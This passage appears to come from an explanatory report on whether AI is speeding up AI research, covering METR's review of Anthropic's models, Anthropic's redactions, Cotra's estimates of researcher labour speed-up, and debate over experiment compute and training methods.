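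*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that the data covered both released and unreleased models. METR did not have unrestricted access to those models or to Anthropic's internal systems.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

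| Basis of METR's estimate | Pace relative to March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's models, other reasonable choices of method | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| All developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | about 2, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

METR offers two possible reasons for the lower figure of 1.4. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier models, which would exaggerate the improvement since. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than other developers do.

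The most recent unreleased models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The unreleased models also rule out the interpretation that there was a single jump when Mythos arrived and otherwise no change of pace. According to Mowshowitz, someone who looked only at released models could see it that way.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but is substantially uncertain. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone has therefore made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Crediting AI with 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives roughly the same figure. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up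 that large by November. Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

Readers can't check much of the reasoning behind these conclusions. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic said the information could help other AI developers speed up. METR notes that much of the removed evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very uncertain about it.

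Partway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety research and making models more capable. One member of METR's team had discussed a job with Anthropic and declined an offer, so a colleague reviewed that person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising the removals could affect its future access to companies.

The access did let METR compare Anthropic's public statements with its private ones. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research significantly but had not doubled its speed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated from one of the private indicators that progress was 1.97 times as fast, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.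 METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but said they might already have crossed the early warning threshold in Anthropic's policy.

### From doubled progress to ten times the labour

If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers by much more than that. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) calculates how much more in three steps. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the evidence that Anthropic removed.

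1. Progress comes from both software and training compute. Since training compute did not speed up, software must have improved more than twice as fast for overall progress to double, perhaps 2.5 to 3 times. To allow for uncertainty about the acceleration and AI's share of it, Cotra uses 2 to 3.
2. Software research needs both labour and experiment compute. If they matter equally and compute grows as before, labour must rise by the square of the software speed-up, which gives 4 to 9.
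3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the new pace. After several months of this, Cotra puts the labour speed-up needed today at about 10.

To illustrate the third step, suppose a lab normally has to double its research input (labour and compute combined) every year to offset research getting harder. If research moves twice as fast, the lab needs a 4-fold increase in a year, but hiring and new chips still provide only a doubling, so AI has to provide the rest. Because research input rises only with the square root of labour, the labour speed-up would have to double after six months at the new pace, from 4–9 times to 8–18 times.

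Cotra notes that her estimate of 10 is close to the speed-up of about 12-fold that Anthropic's staff now informally report from internal models. This is useful support, but weaker than it looks, because staff may overestimate the speed-up and her range is wide enough to fit many answers. If they overestimate as much as the programmers in METR's trial did, the actual speed-up would be 8-fold, which is still near her estimate.

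She says a 10-fold speed-up is equivalent to researchers experiencing ten days for every day that passes outside. She doubts that Anthropic could have achieved as much by hiring any number of people.

The second step depends heavily on how well labour can substitute for experiment compute. The next table repeats that step with other values of σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, again holding experiment compute fixed.

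| Assumption | Labour needed for software research to go 2 times as fast | Labour needed for 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's exponents (σ = 1) | 3.5 | 7.4 |
| Cotra's equal exponents (σ = 1) | 4 | 9 |
| σ = 0.83 | 4.5 | 12 |
| σ = 0.71 | 5.2 | 22 |
| σ = 0.5 | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

If METR is right about the doubling and labour caused it, σ for AI research is probably well above 0.5. That would be the best evidence so far against the view that a shortage of experiment compute is already holding progress close to its old pace. Alternatively, experiment compute may have increased too.

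### The part played by extra compute

Tadepalli argues that it did. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, but a lab can also devote more chips to experiments. When AI makes researchers more productive, they have more ideas to test, so each extra chip becomes more valuable for experiments. Tadepalli therefore expects a sensible lab to raise its experiment compute in proportion to the labour speed-up.

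By Greenblatt's formula, doubling labour alone makes software research about 1.46 times as fast, doubling experiment compute alone makes it 1.37 times as fast, and doubling both makes it exactly twice as fast. Counted in doublings, labour accounts for 55% of the combined gain and compute for 45%. If the two together account for the 80% of Anthropic's acceleration that METR credits to AI, then AI's own share is 55% of that, or 44% of the total.

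Cotra's answer also changes if experiment compute rises as much as labour. Making software research 2 to 3 times as fast then requires a labour speed-up of only 2 to 3, instead of 4 to 9. Kwa's estimate of 2.5 is within the lower range, though it is for the second quarter of 2026 and the labour speed-up has probably grown since. On the same assumption about compute, the staff's figure of 12 would be much too high.

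Tadepalli infers the extra compute from the lab's incentives instead of measuring it, which weakens the argument. A lab that moves chips from serving customers to running experiments loses revenue, and one that wants to buy more may have to wait. The next table shows how AI's share depends on how much experiment compute rose.

| Rise in experiment compute for each doubling of labour | AI's share of the whole acceleration |
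|---|---|
| None beyond the usual growth | 80% |
| 1.4-fold | 57% |
| 2-fold | 44% |

AI's share would fall below half only if experiment compute rose about 1.7-fold for each doubling of labour. That is plausible for a company growing as fast as Anthropic, but far from certain.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a gain from AI. If Anthropic moved chips to experiments because AI had produced more ideas to test, AI indirectly caused that gain too. The distinction between AI's direct contribution and the effect of extra chips still matters for policy, and Tadepalli concludes that it strengthens the case for rules that limit research compute. It also matters for forecasts, because a lab has a limited number of chips serving customers that it can move to experiments.

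Anthropic's code output also suggests that AI's direct contribution is below 80%. The table starts with the growth in code per contributor and applies, in order, Kwa's simplest model, Greenblatt's formula, and the assumption that software provides half of progress.

| Quarter | Code per contributor | Labour speed-up | Pace of software research | Overall pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last quarter of 2025 | 2.5 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
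| First quarter of 2026 | 5.8 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 8 | 2.8 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Even in the second quarter, faster coding explains less than half of the increase from 1 to 1.9, and it explains much less in the earlier quarters. Help with other work would raise the share that AI explains, but longer or less useful code would lower it. So either AI was already helping a great deal with work other than coding, or much of the acceleration had other causes.

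One such cause could be a new training method, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suggests in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running series of comments that began in 2024. Scores on the public index started rising about twice as fast in mid-to-late 2024, when OpenAI introduced models trained by reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good answers) to reason at length. Only OpenAI's models sped up then. Anthropic's models also sped up about twofold in late 2025. nostalgebraist argues that if AI research assistants had caused a second acceleration, the leading models should be improving four times as fast as they did originally, and they are not. Anthropic may instead have benefited later from the same training method.

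This fits METR's view that other factors contributed in late 2025, and it could help explain why the estimate falls to 1.4 with other developers' models included. It less easily explains why progress was still so fast a year later, unless the new method keeps producing gains for a long time, as it seems to have at OpenAI. Anthropic removed evidence that included METR's reasons for crediting AI with most of the current pace, so outsiders can't properly compare the two explanations.

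### Work without clear answers

All these estimates of overall progress depend on tests that a computer or an answer key can mark. The index might therefore hardly change if a model became much better at choosing research questions, but could rise a lot if it improved only at answering exam questions. METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks and regards the link to wider abilities as uncertain. Anthropic's models get nearly everything right on a growing number of the tests, which makes further progress harder to measure.

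The evidence on less clearly specified work is mixed. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude succeeded at 76% of Anthropic's hardest and least specified coding tasks in May 2026, up from 26% six months earlier. This suggests that the improvement extends beyond neat problems. However, Naam found that between June and October, the length of tasks OpenAI's agents could reliably do inside the company grew much more slowly than benchmark trends predicted. He sees this as a sign of how far research inside the labs lags behind benchmark results, and he already considered the present feedback loop far too weak to sustain itself.

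OpenAI's own account is more optimistic. *Research acceleration* (September 2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern". OpenAI defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In November, its agents still finished fewer than half of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. Both can be true, because a person directing an agent can define the task clearly and correct the agent along the way. OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its counts of code and experiments, because people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

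The agents also use a lot of computing power. Udinmwen reports that some OpenAI researchers run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day for coding agents. At $2 per GPU per hour, that would rent about 480 H100s around the clock, which the company could otherwise use for experiments.

METR found that AI at Anthropic could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own. Anthropic researchers told METR they had seen "signs of life", which suggested that such contributions might come soon.
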